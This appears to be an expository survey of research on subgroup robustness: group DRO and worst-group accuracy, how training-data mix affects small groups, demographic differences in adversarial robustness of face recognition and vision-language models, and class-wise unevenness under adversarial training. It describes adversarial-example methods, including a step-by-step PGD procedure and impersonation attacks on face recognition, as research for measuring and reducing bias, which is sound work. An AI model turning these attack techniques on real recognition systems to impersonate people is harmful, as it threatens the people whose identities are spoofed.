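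A simpler method gives every group the same total weight throughout training. In a separate comparison with more tuning, its worst-group accuracy was 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA, not far below group DRO's 91.4% and 88.9%. It did badly on MultiNLI, where the model classifies whether one sentence contradicts another and words such as "never" provide the shortcut. Its worst-group accuracy there was 64.8%, compared with 66.4% for ordinary training and 77.7% for group DRO.

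### Which small groups the methods help

By 2023 there were many methods, most of them developed to address shortcuts. In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compared 20 methods, including ordinary training, on 12 datasets of photographs, text and medical data. They trained more than 10,000 models.

They began by separating the ways in which training data can mislead a model. Suppose an input x consists of core features, which determine the label y (the shape of the bird), and an attribute a, which does not (the background). By Bayes' rule,

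P(y | x) = [P(core | y) / P(core)] × [P(a | y, core) / P(a | core)] × P(y).

The factor with only core features stays the same between training and use. The attribute factor is unreliable if the attribute accompanies one label in the training data, or if some of its values are rare or missing. The last factor, P(y), is unreliable if one label is rarer in training than in use.

Yang and colleagues then split each network into the layers that turn an input into features and the final layer that turns features into an answer. They balanced the training data for one part at a time and measured how worst-group accuracy changed compared with ordinary training.

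| Kind of shift | What is wrong with the training data | Balanced data for the features | Balanced data for the final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | The attribute accompanies one label | −0.3 | +8.1 |
| Class imbalance | One label is rare | −0.2 | +11.9 |
| Attribute imbalance | One attribute value is rare, whatever the label | +1.1 | 0.0 |
| Unseen attribute | Some attribute values are missing | −0.4 | −0.4 |

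When the data had a shortcut or a rare label, ordinary training had already produced useful features, and retraining the final layer was enough to make better use of them. But when an attribute value was rare, balancing the data used to train the final layer made no difference, and balancing the data used to learn the features helped only slightly.

This matters because a demographic group with few examples, spread over all the labels, is a case of attribute imbalance. On MIMIC-CXR, a chest X-ray dataset with this kind of shift, ordinary training reached 68.6% in the worst group, and the best of the other methods reached 68.7%. The large gains on Waterbirds and CelebA are therefore weak evidence of how much the same methods would help an underrepresented age group or ethnic minority.

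### Groups nobody has labelled

Group DRO also requires group labels, which are often unavailable. Without them, it is hard even to decide when to stop training. On six datasets, Yang and colleagues found that stopping at the highest overall accuracy left worst-group accuracy an average of 15.0 points below what the best possible stopping point would have given. Stopping when accuracy on the worst-performing class was highest reduced that gap to 1.8 points, and this method needs no group labels.

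Using group DRO can be risky when only some of the groups are known. Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, proved that every division of a population contains at least one group that is unsafe to leave out of group DRO. If that group is left out, either an ordinary model is already optimal for the remaining groups, or group DRO may select a model that is worse for the missing group than the ordinary one. The theorem does not imply that every omitted group is harmed.

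Their own method uses a model's errors to look for neglected groups. It runs an ordinary network on held-out examples and gives each example a weight that grows exponentially with the probability the network assigned to wrong labels. It then finds the few directions in the network's internal features along which the heavily weighted examples vary most, and learns a correction to the network's output that uses only those directions.

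Without any group labels, this raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 57.6% to 82.8%. The 57.6% from ordinary training is higher than in Sagawa and colleagues' experiment because the set-up differs. On CheXpert, another collection of chest X-rays, worst-group accuracy rose from 41.7% to 75.3%, but average accuracy fell from 88.6% to 79.6%. In earlier experiments by Yang and colleagues, models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower precision on their worst label, meaning that they were wrong more often when they assigned that label. In medicine, this can mean more false alarms.

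Methods that emphasise badly predicted examples can worsen results for the worst group when ordinary training already performs well on it. In GRACE, an international registry of heart patients, ordinary training reached 93.3% in the worst group. Gourabathina and colleagues' method reached 94.2%, a difference within the variation between runs, but two earlier methods, Just Train Twice and Automatic Feature Reweighting, reached only 67.2% and 52.7%. A high error may also come from a wrong or poisoned label instead of a neglected group, and Gourabathina and colleagues' method cannot distinguish these causes.

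Another approach is to estimate the groups from the data, as in the TabPFN simulation described earlier. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* also tested this on five tabular datasets, including records of income, loan defaults and online shopping. Worst-group accuracy averaged 47.9% for TabPFN as supplied, 48.0% after ordinary fine-tuning and 72.6% after fine-tuning for the worst estimated group. As in CelebA, the groups in these tests combine a trait with the correct answer, so some of the gain may come from predicting a rarer answer more often. The gain was smaller on US census data, averaging 4.3 points within three states, and in Massachusetts worst-group accuracy fell from 77.0% to 70.9%.

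A modest number of group labels may help more than a clever method that avoids them. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ProME*, trained networks without group labels and then refitted the final layer on held-out examples that had them. Worst-group accuracy averaged 87.0% over Waterbirds, CelebA and a set of online comments. The best earlier method with the same access to labels had 83.9%, though in experiments with a different set-up. In a comparison under matched conditions, two ways of training the network gave 78.9% and 69.0% before the refit, but the refit removed this difference, raising them to 90.3% and 90.6%.

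### When groups are many and small

Waterbirds has four groups, far fewer than a real population. In *Stylized Meta-Album*, Mussard, Gauffre and colleagues (2025) built datasets with up to 144 groups by redrawing photographs of birds, plants, aircraft and other subjects in different visual styles. Each combination of subject and style is a group, so K subjects and K styles give K² groups. The researchers showed each subject mainly in one style and kept only a fraction of the training images, often 10%, for every other combination. With K = 12, this produces 12 large groups and 132 small ones.

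At K = 12, no method without group labels did significantly better than ordinary training on any of the eight datasets. Mussard and colleagues suggest that variety itself makes a network rely less on shortcuts. But on the harder datasets, worst-group accuracy was close to zero for most methods, even when average accuracy was fairly high. Scores that are all near zero can't be used to rank methods, so the methods may differ more than these results show.

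Worst-group accuracy falls as the number of groups rises, even if the model is equally accurate on all of them. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 80% in every group and the test set has 25 examples from each. Some groups will get harder examples by chance, and worst-group accuracy is the lowest score among them. On average, it would be about 72% with four groups and about 57% with 144. With 2,500 examples per group, it would be about 78% even with 144 groups. A low worst-group accuracy is therefore weak evidence of a real gap unless the researchers report how many test examples the group had.

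The same noise makes it harder to tune a model. Mussard and colleagues chose the training settings by average accuracy over the three worst groups instead of accuracy on the single worst. This raised worst-group accuracy on the test images for a difficult set of textures with four or more subjects and styles. With eight subjects and styles, even choosing by overall accuracy worked slightly better than choosing by worst-group accuracy.

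Small numbers cause a similar problem in training, because a few examples may not be typical of their group. If the 56 waterbirds on land happen to be mostly gulls, a model can do well on all of them and still fail on ducks. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (Jo, Kim and Chae, 2025) extends group DRO to allow for this. The extended method minimises the worst loss that could arise if each group's true distribution differed from its training examples by up to ε/√n, where n is again the group's size. A group with 56 examples gets an allowance about eight times as large as one with 3,498. Jo and colleagues also re-split the data so that a small group's test examples differed from its training examples, and found that existing methods then consistently failed.

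### How much more data repairs

Without any new images, the difference between average and worst-group accuracy fell from 37.3 points to 3.2 on Waterbirds and from 53.7 to 5.6 on CelebA, with a small loss of average accuracy. The main cause of the gap was the shortcut, rather than too few images to learn what the birds or the hair looked like. The network had already learned general visual features from other photographs, which probably reduced the number of examples it needed.

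Removing training data can improve worst-group accuracy. Pan and colleagues took a variant of Waterbirds with 9,000 training images, on which worst-group accuracy was 37.6%. Repeating images from the small groups until all four groups were the same size gave 36.6%. They then used the derivative of their theoretical accuracy formula to choose an unequal mix. Repeating images to reach such a mix gave 54.1%, while discarding images from the larger groups gave 84.8%. Repeating an image increases its weight in training but adds no information, and a network that has already fitted the image learns little more from it. Discarding images weakens the correlation between background and bird.

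Collecting new examples is another matter, because it adds information. *Representation Matters* (2021) treats the composition of a dataset as part of the design of a machine learning system. To plan it well, a designer has to know how a group's error depends on the group's own data and on everyone else's. If m of the n training examples come from the group, a simple curve for its error is

error ≈ a/mᵖ + b/n^q + c.

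The term with m falls only when more examples come from the group itself, while the term with n falls when examples are added from any group. The amount of data does not affect c. The constants vary by group and task.

Suppose that p and q are both ½, and that a group supplies m = 400 of n = 10,000 examples. If the group's error in per cent is 100/√m + 100/√n + 5, it starts at 11%. Adding 1,200 examples from the group lowers it to 8.4%, while adding 1,200 from other people lowers it only to 10.9%. If the group instead has much more in common with the rest of the population, its error might be 10/√m + 500/√n + 5, which starts at 10.5%. The same additions then lower it to about 10.0% and 10.2% respectively. Returns diminish in both cases, because halving the term with m takes four times as many examples from the group.

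According to *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025), which of these cases applies depends on how clearly the groups separate in the model's internal features. This fits the curve, since a model can learn little from the majority's examples about people it represents quite differently. The paper includes a proof under certain assumptions, tests on a range of datasets and models, and a warning that estimates of separation from small samples are unreliable. This makes it hard to tell in advance which case applies to a small group.

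Pan and colleagues checked their theoretical result about unequal mixes by training networks on 343 mixes of four groups for each of four datasets. Many unequal mixes matched or beat the balanced one. The researchers also adjusted datasets step by step, and accuracy improved faster when they followed their derivative than when they moved towards equal shares. They ran this test only from three starting mixes where their theory had predicted a clear difference.

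Data from outside the task can also help. Yang and colleagues found that worst-group accuracy rose consistently when they pretrained image networks on larger and more varied collections of photographs. For a rare demographic group, this may be more promising than reweighting, which had almost no effect on MIMIC-CXR.

None of this reduces c, which includes the errors made when the same input has different correct answers in different groups, as in the blood-test example. Experiments on Waterbirds can't measure that part of the gap, because a bird's shape indicates the correct label on any background.

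## Experiments that attack finished models and compare demographic groups

A model can be equally accurate on two groups and still be easier to attack on one of them. To test for this, researchers alter the inputs to a finished model and record how large a change is needed for an attack to succeed on members of each group. Most have used photographs of faces. Their results disagree about which groups are easier to attack, partly because the experiments define a successful attack differently.

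### Measuring robustness bias

Nanda, Dooley and colleagues (2020) introduced the term robustness bias in *Fairness Through Robustness*. They define it as a model's tendency to place members of some group significantly closer to the decision boundary, or significantly farther from it, than everyone else. In one of their illustrations, a boundary classifies every member of two groups correctly, but an attacker who can change each input only by a limited amount can reverse the classification for 70% of one group and 30% of the other. With a second boundary that is equally accurate on the same points, the attacker can reverse it for 30% of each group.

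For a group P and a distance τ, they calculate

I(τ) = (members of P that the model classifies correctly and that lie farther than τ from the boundary) / (all members of P).

Plotted against τ, this gives a falling curve. At τ = 0 its height is the group's ordinary accuracy, and at any larger τ it is the group's robust accuracy against changes of up to that size. A steep fall means that many members are close to the boundary. To turn the curve into a single score, Nanda and colleagues compare the area under it with the area under the average curve of the other groups:

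σ = (area for P − area for the others) / (area for the others).

A negative score means that the group is less robust than the rest.

Like robust accuracy, the score counts ordinary errors against a group, because the area under the group's curve equals its accuracy multiplied by the average boundary distance of its correctly classified members. Suppose this average distance is 0.4 in two groups, but the model is right for 60% of one and 75% of the other. The areas are 0.24 and 0.30, so the first group scores −0.20 even though its correctly classified members are no easier to attack. The formal definition avoids this problem because, unlike the score, it includes only correct answers.

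A formula gives the exact distance from an input to a linear classifier's boundary. A deep network's boundary is too irregular for that, so Nanda and colleagues estimated upper and lower bounds on the distance. For the upper bound, they used two standard attacks, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner. If an attack alters the answer with a change of size 0.5, the boundary is at most 0.5 away. For the lower bound, they used randomised smoothing, which replaces the model with a version that averages the model's answers over many noisy copies of the input. The more consistent those answers are, the larger the distance within which the smoothed version will, with high probability, keep its answer. This lower bound applies to the smoothed version, not the original model.

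Nanda and colleagues checked both kinds of estimate against exact calculations for 151 groups from five datasets. Each attack gave the same sign as the exact score for 125 groups (83%), and smoothing did so for 101 (67%). Random guessing would have matched about 75. Of the 151 groups, 130 were classes in the CIFAR datasets, most of them kinds of object or animal, and only 21 came from the two face datasets.

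Deep networks had no exact answer to compare with. The two attacks agreed on the sign in 708 of 755 combinations of group and network, but similar methods can make similar errors. Smoothing agreed with the attacks about 73% of the time on UTKFace, a dataset of faces, but only 54% of the time on CIFAR-100. A small difference between groups is therefore weak evidence if only one method detects it.

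### Black and Asian faces in UTKFace

UTKFace contains about 23,700 photographs labelled by age, gender and race. Nanda and colleagues trained six networks to sort the faces into five age bands, a task they consider flawed and used only for demonstration. Test accuracy ranged from 66% to 71%. In all six networks, images labelled Black were less robust than the rest and images labelled Asian were more robust, though the size of these differences varied considerably between networks.

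The number of images per group does not explain this pattern. *Reducing Racial Bias in Facial Age Prediction using Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2021) gives the counts below. *Exploring Vision Language Models for Facial Attribute Recognition* (2024) gives slightly different counts, but the four largest groups are in the same order.

| Label in UTKFace | Images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| White | 10,078 | 42.5% |
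| Black | 4,526 | 19.1% |
| Indian | 3,975 | 16.8% |
| Asian | 3,434 | 14.5% |
| Other | 1,692 | 7.1% |

Underrepresentation alone doesn't explain the result, although comparing only the Black and White groups might suggest that it does. The Asian group is about a quarter smaller than the Black group but was more robust. Group size may still contribute, but another cause must outweigh it here.

Age is one possible explanation for the differences between racial groups. Images of people aged 15 or under were more robust in every network, and images of people aged 40 to 60 were less robust. Since the boundaries in this task separate age bands, a racial group with many photographs of children would look robust whatever its share of the data, much as the mix of labels moved the boundary in the two-class example. Comparing racial groups within one age band would test this explanation. Differences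 in lighting or image quality could matter too.

Pre-training may be another cause. Five of the six networks had learned general visual features from ImageNet before training on UTKFace, while the sixth started from scratch. After one pass through the UTKFace images, the sixth showed almost no robustness bias because it was still close to guessing. The other five already had clear differences between groups, some of which persisted to the end of training. Nanda and colleagues concluded that pre-training introduces its own biases.

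That comparison cannot separate the two sources completely, because a pre-trained network also learns a lot about age in a single pass. Pre-training cannot be the whole cause either, because the network trained from scratch also ended up less robust on images labelled Black. Still, a group's share of UTKFace is only part of what a pre-trained network has learned from.

Nanda and colleagues also retrained some networks with a penalty on the difference in robustness between groups. The penalty narrowed the difference on both CIFAR-10 and UTKFace, so at least part of it depends on how the network is trained.

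### Impersonation in face recognition

While an age classifier chooses among five answers, a face recognition system has to tell thousands of people apart. It turns each photograph into a list of numbers, called features, and compares them with the features of known faces.

In *Measurement-driven Security Analysis of Imperceptible Impersonation Attacks*, Li, Khalil and colleagues (2020) studied attacks that make a face recognition system mistake one person for another. They used VGG-Face, a network trained on photographs of 2,622 celebrities, most of them white. They measured the size of a change to an image as the typical shift in a pixel's brightness on a scale from 0 to 255, and found that changes above 2 were easy to see. Within that limit, they could make the network mistake one white woman for 58% of the other people in the dataset, compared with 17.7% for an Asian man and 6.5% for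 an Indian man. Li and colleagues suggested that the white woman could impersonate more people because the dataset contains more white people, and so more targets who resemble her.

With one person per description, the difference may come from the individuals or their photographs. Li and colleagues also compared larger groups, but the impersonators were always young white men. Within the same limit, they could pass for 31.85% of young Black men and around 40% of young white women or older white men. At a stricter limit of 1.5, they could pass for 25.65% of other young white men, compared with an average of 10.4% for random pairs of people.

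In this experiment, the underrepresented group was harder for white attackers to impersonate. Li and colleagues did not test Black men impersonating other Black men, so the result may reflect the difficulty of impersonating someone from another group rather than any protection for the smaller group. Their data included only 69 young Black men and too few young Black women to form a group.

### Hiding from face recognition

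*Face-Off* (Chandrasekaran, Gao and colleagues, 2020) describes a tool that lets people alter their own photographs so that companies cannot recognise them. A successful attack therefore protects the person in the photograph. The researchers designed the alterations on models they controlled and tested them on commercial services from Microsoft, Amazon and Face++. An alteration is said to transfer if it fools a model other than the one it was designed on.

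Chandrasekaran and colleagues noticed that even large alterations to some people's faces, including those of people from minorities, did not transfer to the commercial services. They stressed that this observation came from their experience with the tool and was not conclusive. Their tests of the tool's settings used photographs of only ten celebrities. They suggested that the training data for both their own models and the commercial ones might be biased.

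*FairDeFace* (Moosavi Khorzooghi, Thota and colleagues, 2025) summarises a related finding by Rosenberg and colleagues that minority faces needed larger alterations than majority faces to achieve the same concealment. Measured by boundary distance, the minority faces are therefore harder to attack, but this puts the people concerned at a disadvantage because they have to accept either more visible damage to their photographs or less privacy.

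Moosavi Khorzooghi and colleagues ran more than 500 experiments on seven ways of hiding a face, from pixelation to replacing it with a generated one. Differences between groups depended more on the hiding method and the recognition system than on the dataset. Some methods could not process a significant number of photographs, especially those of Asian women and Black men, because they rely on software that must first detect the face. These methods do not protect people whose faces the software misses.

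### When a gap disappears with access to the system

Such comparisons depend heavily on what the attacker knows, as Kim, Paik and colleagues (2025) show in *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation*. They generated artificial faces that look unlike a chosen person but that a recognition system accepts as that person. They tested these on Amazon's face comparison service, first without querying it beforehand and then after sending it a set of queries. They counted an attempt as successful if the service accepted the match and the generated face had the intended race or gender.

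| Generated face | Without queries | With queries | With queries, strict threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 62.8% | 98.2% | 41.0% |
| Black | 22.2% | 99.2% | 40.8% |
| Asian | 35.6% | 98.8% | 24.6% |
| Male | 23.8% | 94.2% | 14.6% |
| Female | 33.2% | 92.0% | 8.6% |

Without queries, attacks using White faces succeeded nearly three times as often as those using Black faces, but this difference disappeared when the attacks used queries. Success rates so close to 100% could hide a real difference, but attacks using Black and White faces still succeeded equally often at the stricter threshold, which Amazon recommends for law enforcement. Attacks using Asian faces succeeded less often at that threshold. A mismatch between the researchers' own models and Amazon's is therefore a better explanation for the low rate for Black faces in the first column than any resistance in Amazon's service.

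The ranking also changed with the software used to generate the faces. On an openly available recognition system and a standard set of photographs, Kim and colleagues succeeded with 99.9% of White faces and 88.0% of Black faces using one generator, but with 84.4% and 85.1% using another. All these figures are grouped by the race of the generated face, not of the person it passes for, so they do not measure whose identity is easiest to steal.

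### Celebrities and vision-language models

In May 2026, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues reported similar tests on vision-language models, which answer questions about images, in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*. They took photographs of ten public figures and altered each one nine times, each time to make the models see a different one of the other nine people. They asked four commercial or openly available models who was in each of the 90 images. Depending on the model, the answers failed to name the real person in 84% to 96% of cases and named the intended person in only 22% to 54%.

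When both people in a pair were white, or both South Asian, the models named the intended person 62% of the time. When one or both people were Black, the rate was at most 29% for any combination of groups. Attacks also succeeded more often when both people were the same gender, and least often (23%) when the photograph showed a man and the intended person was a woman.

These figures come from three white, three Black and two South Asian celebrities. Two people form only two ordered pairs, so the 62% for South Asian celebrities is based on two altered images, each shown to four models. Zhang and colleagues consider the racial groups too small for statistically meaningful conclusions, and note that pose, camera angle, composition and skin tone may have affected the results.

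The experiment is also a poor test of underrepresentation because a world-famous singer or actor may appear in many training images, whatever their racial group's share of the data. The researchers designed the alterations on public models and relied on them transferring to other models, so the low rate for Black celebrities could have the same cause as the low rate for Black faces in the first column of Kim and colleagues' results.

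### Why a group can be both easier and harder to attack

Some of these results are compatible because the attacks measure different things. A system may fail to recognise a member of the group, mistake someone else for a member, or mistake a member for someone else. A group can be vulnerable to one of these errors and well protected against another.

Suppose a system describes each face by a single number and identifies it as the known person with the nearest number. Three people from a large group have the numbers 0, 10 and 20. Three people from a small group have 60, 62 and 64, which are closer together because the system has not learned the features that distinguish them.

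| Error | Smallest shift needed |
|---|---|
| The system mistakes the person at 10 for anyone else | just over 5 |
| The system mistakes the person at 62 for anyone else | just over 1 |
| The system takes the person at 62 for the person at 60 | just over 1 |
| The system takes the person at 20 for the person at 60 | just over 20 |
| The system takes the person at 60 for the person at 20 | just over 20 |

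Two correct measurements can lead to opposite conclusions about the small group's robustness. The group appears much less robust if the test measures only how easily the system misreads a face, but much more robust if members of the large group impersonate members of the small one, as in the test by Li and colleagues.

Poor learning can also make a face harder to hide. Many systems accept any two photographs whose features are close enough, rather than looking for the nearest known person. If a system has learned little about what distinguishes the members of a group, altering one of their faces may barely change its features, so the altered photograph still matches the original. This would fit the finding that minority faces need larger alterations. The system would also be more likely to confuse different members of the group with one another when nobody is attacking it.

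Alterations designed on one model can cause errors on another without causing the specific error the attacker wanted. Li and colleagues tried 10,000 images designed for VGG-Face on a second network, which misidentified most of them but identified none as the intended person. If the attacker's own model has learned a group poorly, alterations designed on it may exploit quirks that other models do not share, and so transfer badly. The attacked system then looks robust for that group only because the attacker's model represented the group poorly.

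The low rate between Black celebrities fits this last explanation better than it fits the numerical example, in which two members of the small group are easy to confuse. With so few people, chance alone could also explain the low rate.

### What a decisive experiment would vary

None of these studies changed a group's share of the training data and then measured how easy the group was to attack. Race, image quality, label mix and training share varied together, or the share was unknown. An experiment on accuracy in *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets* (2021) shows how to separate these factors by keeping the total amount of training data fixed at 5,000 and changing its racial mix.

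| African / Asian / Caucasian / Indian training data | Accuracy on African faces | Accuracy on Caucasian faces |
|---|---|---|
| 0 / 0 / 0 / 5,000 | 58.4% | 70.6% |
| 1,250 / 0 / 0 / 3,750 | 71.3% | 73.2% |
| 2,500 / 0 / 0 / 2,500 | 74.9% | 74.3% |
| 1,250 / 1,250 / 1,250 / 1,250 | 71.7% | 80.7% |

Accuracy on African faces rose with their share of the training data. Yet with equal shares, accuracy was still nine points higher on Caucasian faces, and even with no Caucasian faces in the training data, accuracy on them nearly matched the best result for African faces. Comparing two groups in one model therefore cannot isolate the effect of share. Comparing the same group at different shares is more useful.

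A decisive experiment would train networks on a series of mixes like these, with each group underrepresented in turn, and then attack the networks. If a small share brings the boundary closer, white faces should become easier to attack when they are rare, just as Black faces should. If Black faces stay closer to the boundary at every share, the cause lies in the photographs, the labels or the task.

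Researchers would have to vary the number of examples from a group separately from the group's share of the data. In one series, the group's examples would stay fixed while the rest of the data grew, and in another they would grow along with the rest. Each group would need the same mix of labels and similar image quality. Researchers would train some networks from scratch, so that pre-training could not bring in unknown data, and repeat each run to measure how much results vary by chance.

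For each network, they would record all three kinds of error, using only photographs that the network recognises correctly before the attack. They would use both transfer attacks and attacks with full access to the network, because only full-access attacks come close to measuring boundary distance. They would also need far more people than the studies of celebrities had. With success rates near 50% and 100 people per group, chance can easily produce a difference of up to 14 percentage points between two equally robust groups. With 1,000 people per group, that falls to about 4 points.

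## Experiments on adversarial training and uneven robustness

Adversarial training, the standard method for training a model to resist altered inputs, protects some kinds of input much better than others, even when every kind has the same number of training examples. It often protects rare kinds even less. Nearly all the evidence concerns classes, the answers a model can give (such as "cat" or "car"), rather than groups of people.

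### How adversarial training works

Ordinary training looks for the parameters θ that make the average loss as small as possible. Adversarial training lets an attacker alter each example first, and looks for

min over θ of the average, over all examples (x, y), of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ].

The inner part finds the change δ that does the most harm to the current model f within the limit ε. The outer part adjusts the model to reduce that harm. Nobody can solve either part exactly for a deep network, so the training procedure alternates between them. Xian, Yang and Yu (2026), in *Manifold-Constrained Adversarial Training for Long-Tailed Robustness via Geometric Alignment*, used typical settings for small photographs, with a limit of 8 levels on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. One training step goes as follows:

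1. Take 128 labelled photographs and change each pixel at random by up to 8 levels.
2. Work out whether brightening or darkening each pixel would increase the loss, and shift the pixel by 2 levels in that direction. If its total change now exceeds 8 levels, cut it back to 8.
3. Repeat the previous step until each photograph has had ten such shifts.
4. Adjust the model's parameters to lower the loss on the altered photographs, keeping their original labels.

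The search for harmful changes is called projected gradient descent (PGD). It restarts for every batch because the model has changed since the last one.

Adversarial training takes the worst case over changes to each image, not over classes or groups. It still averages the resulting losses across the training set, so each class counts in proportion to its share of the data, as in ordinary training.

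### Uneven protection in balanced data

In *To be Robust or to be Fair* (2020), Xu, Liu and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10, which has the same number of photographs in each of its ten classes. They reported detailed results for the two classes with the lowest error after ordinary training and the two with the highest. The last column below gives the share of correct answers that the attack turned into errors.

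| Class | Ordinary training, no attack | Adversarial training, no attack | Adversarial training, under attack | Correct answers reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 98.2% | 93.9% | 65.7% | 30% |
| Ship | 96.5% | 93.6% | 59.2% | 37% |
| Dog | 90.0% | 73.1% | 33.6% | 54% |
| Cat | 88.7% | 65.2% | 17.3% | 73% |

With ordinary training, the attack succeeded on every image in every class. Adversarial training therefore made cats harder to attack, but it helped them much less than it helped cars and lowered their ordinary accuracy far more (by 23.5 points, compared with 4.3 for cars). The low ordinary accuracy on cats doesn't fully explain their low robust accuracy, because the attack also reversed a larger share of the correct answers on cats.

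Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness*, found similar differences between classes on several image datasets. Networks without adversarial training already had these differences, and adversarial training tended to widen them. The same classes were usually weak whatever the network's design. On CIFAR-10, different networks had similar patterns of strong and weak classes, with a similarity above 0.93, where 1 means the same pattern. Changing the training settings also made little difference.

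Benz and colleagues concluded that the cause lies mainly in the data. They suggested that a class is weak when it looks much like another class, as cats look like dogs, and the networks' mistakes fit this explanation.

Giving every class the same number of images does not prevent uneven robustness in smaller networks either. In *FERD*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) studied methods that use artificial images to transfer robustness from a large network to a small one. The small networks were weak on mostly the same classes as the large one, but had wider gaps in robustness between classes, even though each class made up an equal share of the artificial images.

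### Why hard classes lose more

Xu and colleagues explained the unevenness with a model of two equally common classes, one of which is more spread out and therefore harder to classify. Suppose scores are normally distributed, with a mean of −2 and a standard deviation of 1 in the easy class, and a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2 in the hard class. The best single cut-off is −0.34 without an attacker. If an attacker can shift any score by up to 0.5, it moves to −0.08, closer to the hard class.

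| Cut-off | Easy class, no attack | Hard class, no attack | Easy class, under attack | Hard class, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.34 (fewest errors without an attack) | 4.8% | 12.1% | 12.3% | 17.9% |
| −0.08 (fewest errors under attack) | 2.8% | 14.9% | 7.8% | 21.5% |

The cut-off moves because the easy class is more tightly packed. A shift of 0.5 pushes many of its members across the old cut-off, so moving the cut-off away from them prevents more errors than it causes in the hard class. Xu and colleagues proved that, compared with the best linear classifier without an attacker, the best linear classifier under attack always has a higher ordinary error on the hard class and a lower one on the easy class. Their proof assumes the attacker's limit is too small to make the two centres meet.

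Adversarial training usually lowers average accuracy, and they chose this model partly to rule out the possibility that the gap between classes grows only because there are more errors. In the example, the average error without an attack rises only from 8.5% to 8.8%, but the gap between the classes grows from 7 points to 12.

### Training for equal robustness

The remedy that Xu and colleagues proposed minimises average error under attack, subject to two constraints. No class's ordinary error may exceed the average by more than a small amount, and the same goes for its error under attack. They divided the error under attack into two parts:

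error under attack = ordinary error + boundary error.

Boundary error is the share of images that the model classifies correctly but that an attacker can turn into errors. For cats, the 82.7% error under attack is the sum of 34.8% error on unaltered images and 47.9% boundary error. Weighting these two parts separately lets training concentrate on whichever is too high, whereas giving more weight to a class's total error under attack would increase the weight on both. The method can also raise the perturbation limit ε for a weak class during training, so that the model learns a wider margin around that class.

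Benz and colleagues found that giving more weight to weak classes lowered overall accuracy or robustness. Some later methods reduced this loss. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation*, changed the labels instead of the weights. A softened label gives most of the probability to the correct class and spreads the rest over the others. When they softened labels less for hard classes and more for easy ones, accuracy under attack in the two hardest classes of CIFAR-10 rose from 24.2% to 30.2% and from 30.9% to 39.1%. The average over all classes stayed at about 52%.

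*Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025) presents another method, which considerably improved robust accuracy on cats and deer but slightly reduced it for some of the strongest classes. These methods reduce the gap in robust accuracy between classes, but some of it remains.

### What class imbalance adds

Xu and colleagues assumed equally common classes. In *Understanding the Impact of Adversarial Robustness on Accuracy Disparity*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022) studied the case where one class is R times as common as the other. Their main model uses a linear classifier and two classes that follow multidimensional bell curves with the same shape but different centres. They assumed unlimited data, so none of the effects can come from a shortage of examples.

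Their theorem gives the errors without an attack, both for the best ordinary classifier and for the best classifier under attack. In simplified notation,

minority error = Φ(−a + (ln R)/b) and majority error = Φ(−a − (ln R)/b),

where Φ(z) is the fraction of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The number a is half the distance between the class centres, measured in standard deviations along the direction the classifier relies on. The number b is the distance that would remain between the centres after an attacker had moved them as close together as the limit allows. For the ordinary classifier there is no attacker, so b is the full distance.

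To prepare for an attack, the classifier has to stop relying on features that an attacker can easily alter, which generally reduces a and raises the error in both classes. The attacker also reduces b, which makes the term with ln R larger. That term widens the gap between the classes by raising the error in the minority class and lowering it in the majority class. If the classes are equally common, ln R is zero and only the increase from the robustness requirement remains.

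An example from Hu and colleagues shows how large the effect can be. Each input has 4 strong features, which average 1 in one class and −1 in the other, and 48 weak features, which average 0.5 and −0.5. All have a standard deviation of 1. An attacker who can shift every feature by 0.75 can reverse the signs of the weak features' averages, so the robust classifier ignores those features. The ratio of majority to minority cases, R, is e², or about 7.4, so the minority class makes up 12% of cases.

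| Classifier | a | b | Error, equal classes | Minority error, R = 7.4 | Majority error, R = 7.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4 | 8 | 0.003% | 0.009% | 0.001% |
| Robust | 2 | 1 | 2.3% | 50% | 0.003% |

The robustness requirement alone raises the error from almost zero to 2.3%. Imbalance then raises the minority class's error from 2.3% to 50% and brings the majority class's error back to almost zero. In the earlier one-dimensional example, with a rare class of 5%, the classifier had only one direction to use, so imbalance caused the whole effect.

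Hu and colleagues' theorem does not cover accuracy under attack, but we can calculate it for the same example. Under attack, the robust classifier misclassifies 93% of the minority class and 0.6% of the majority class. Its overall error is 11.7%, barely better than the 11.9% it would get by always predicting the majority class. When the attacker is strong relative to the differences between the classes, minimising average error can mean misclassifying almost all of the minority class.

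A larger limit ε makes b smaller still, so the model predicts a wider gap in ordinary accuracy. *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Fairness* (Ma, Wang and Liu, 2022) reports experiments in which stronger attacks during training also widened the gap in robust accuracy between classes. Hu and colleagues reported serious errors in one of the paper's proofs, but the experimental finding does not depend on that proof.

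### Heavier tails can reverse the result

Hu and colleagues also analysed the Cauchy distribution, which looks like a bell curve in the middle but has much heavier tails, so extreme values are fairly common instead of very rare. Imbalance has a different effect under this distribution than under a bell curve.

With normal distributions, an input far enough on the minority's side is always more likely to belong to the minority, however rare that class is. With Cauchy distributions, the evidence for the minority has an upper limit, because a very extreme value is almost as likely in either class. If R is large enough, both the ordinary and the robust classifier assign every input to the majority. The accuracy gap between the classes is then 100 points with or without adversarial training, so adversarial training cannot widen it.

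If the centres are far apart and the imbalance is moderate, making the classifier robust reduces the accuracy gap between the classes. In one example, the classes follow one-dimensional Cauchy distributions of scale 1 centred at −5 and 5, and the first class is twice as common as the second. If an attacker can shift scores by up to 1, the best cut-off moves towards the majority class, from 0.89 to 0.73, and the gap in accuracy without an attack falls from 2.3 to 1.8 percentage points.

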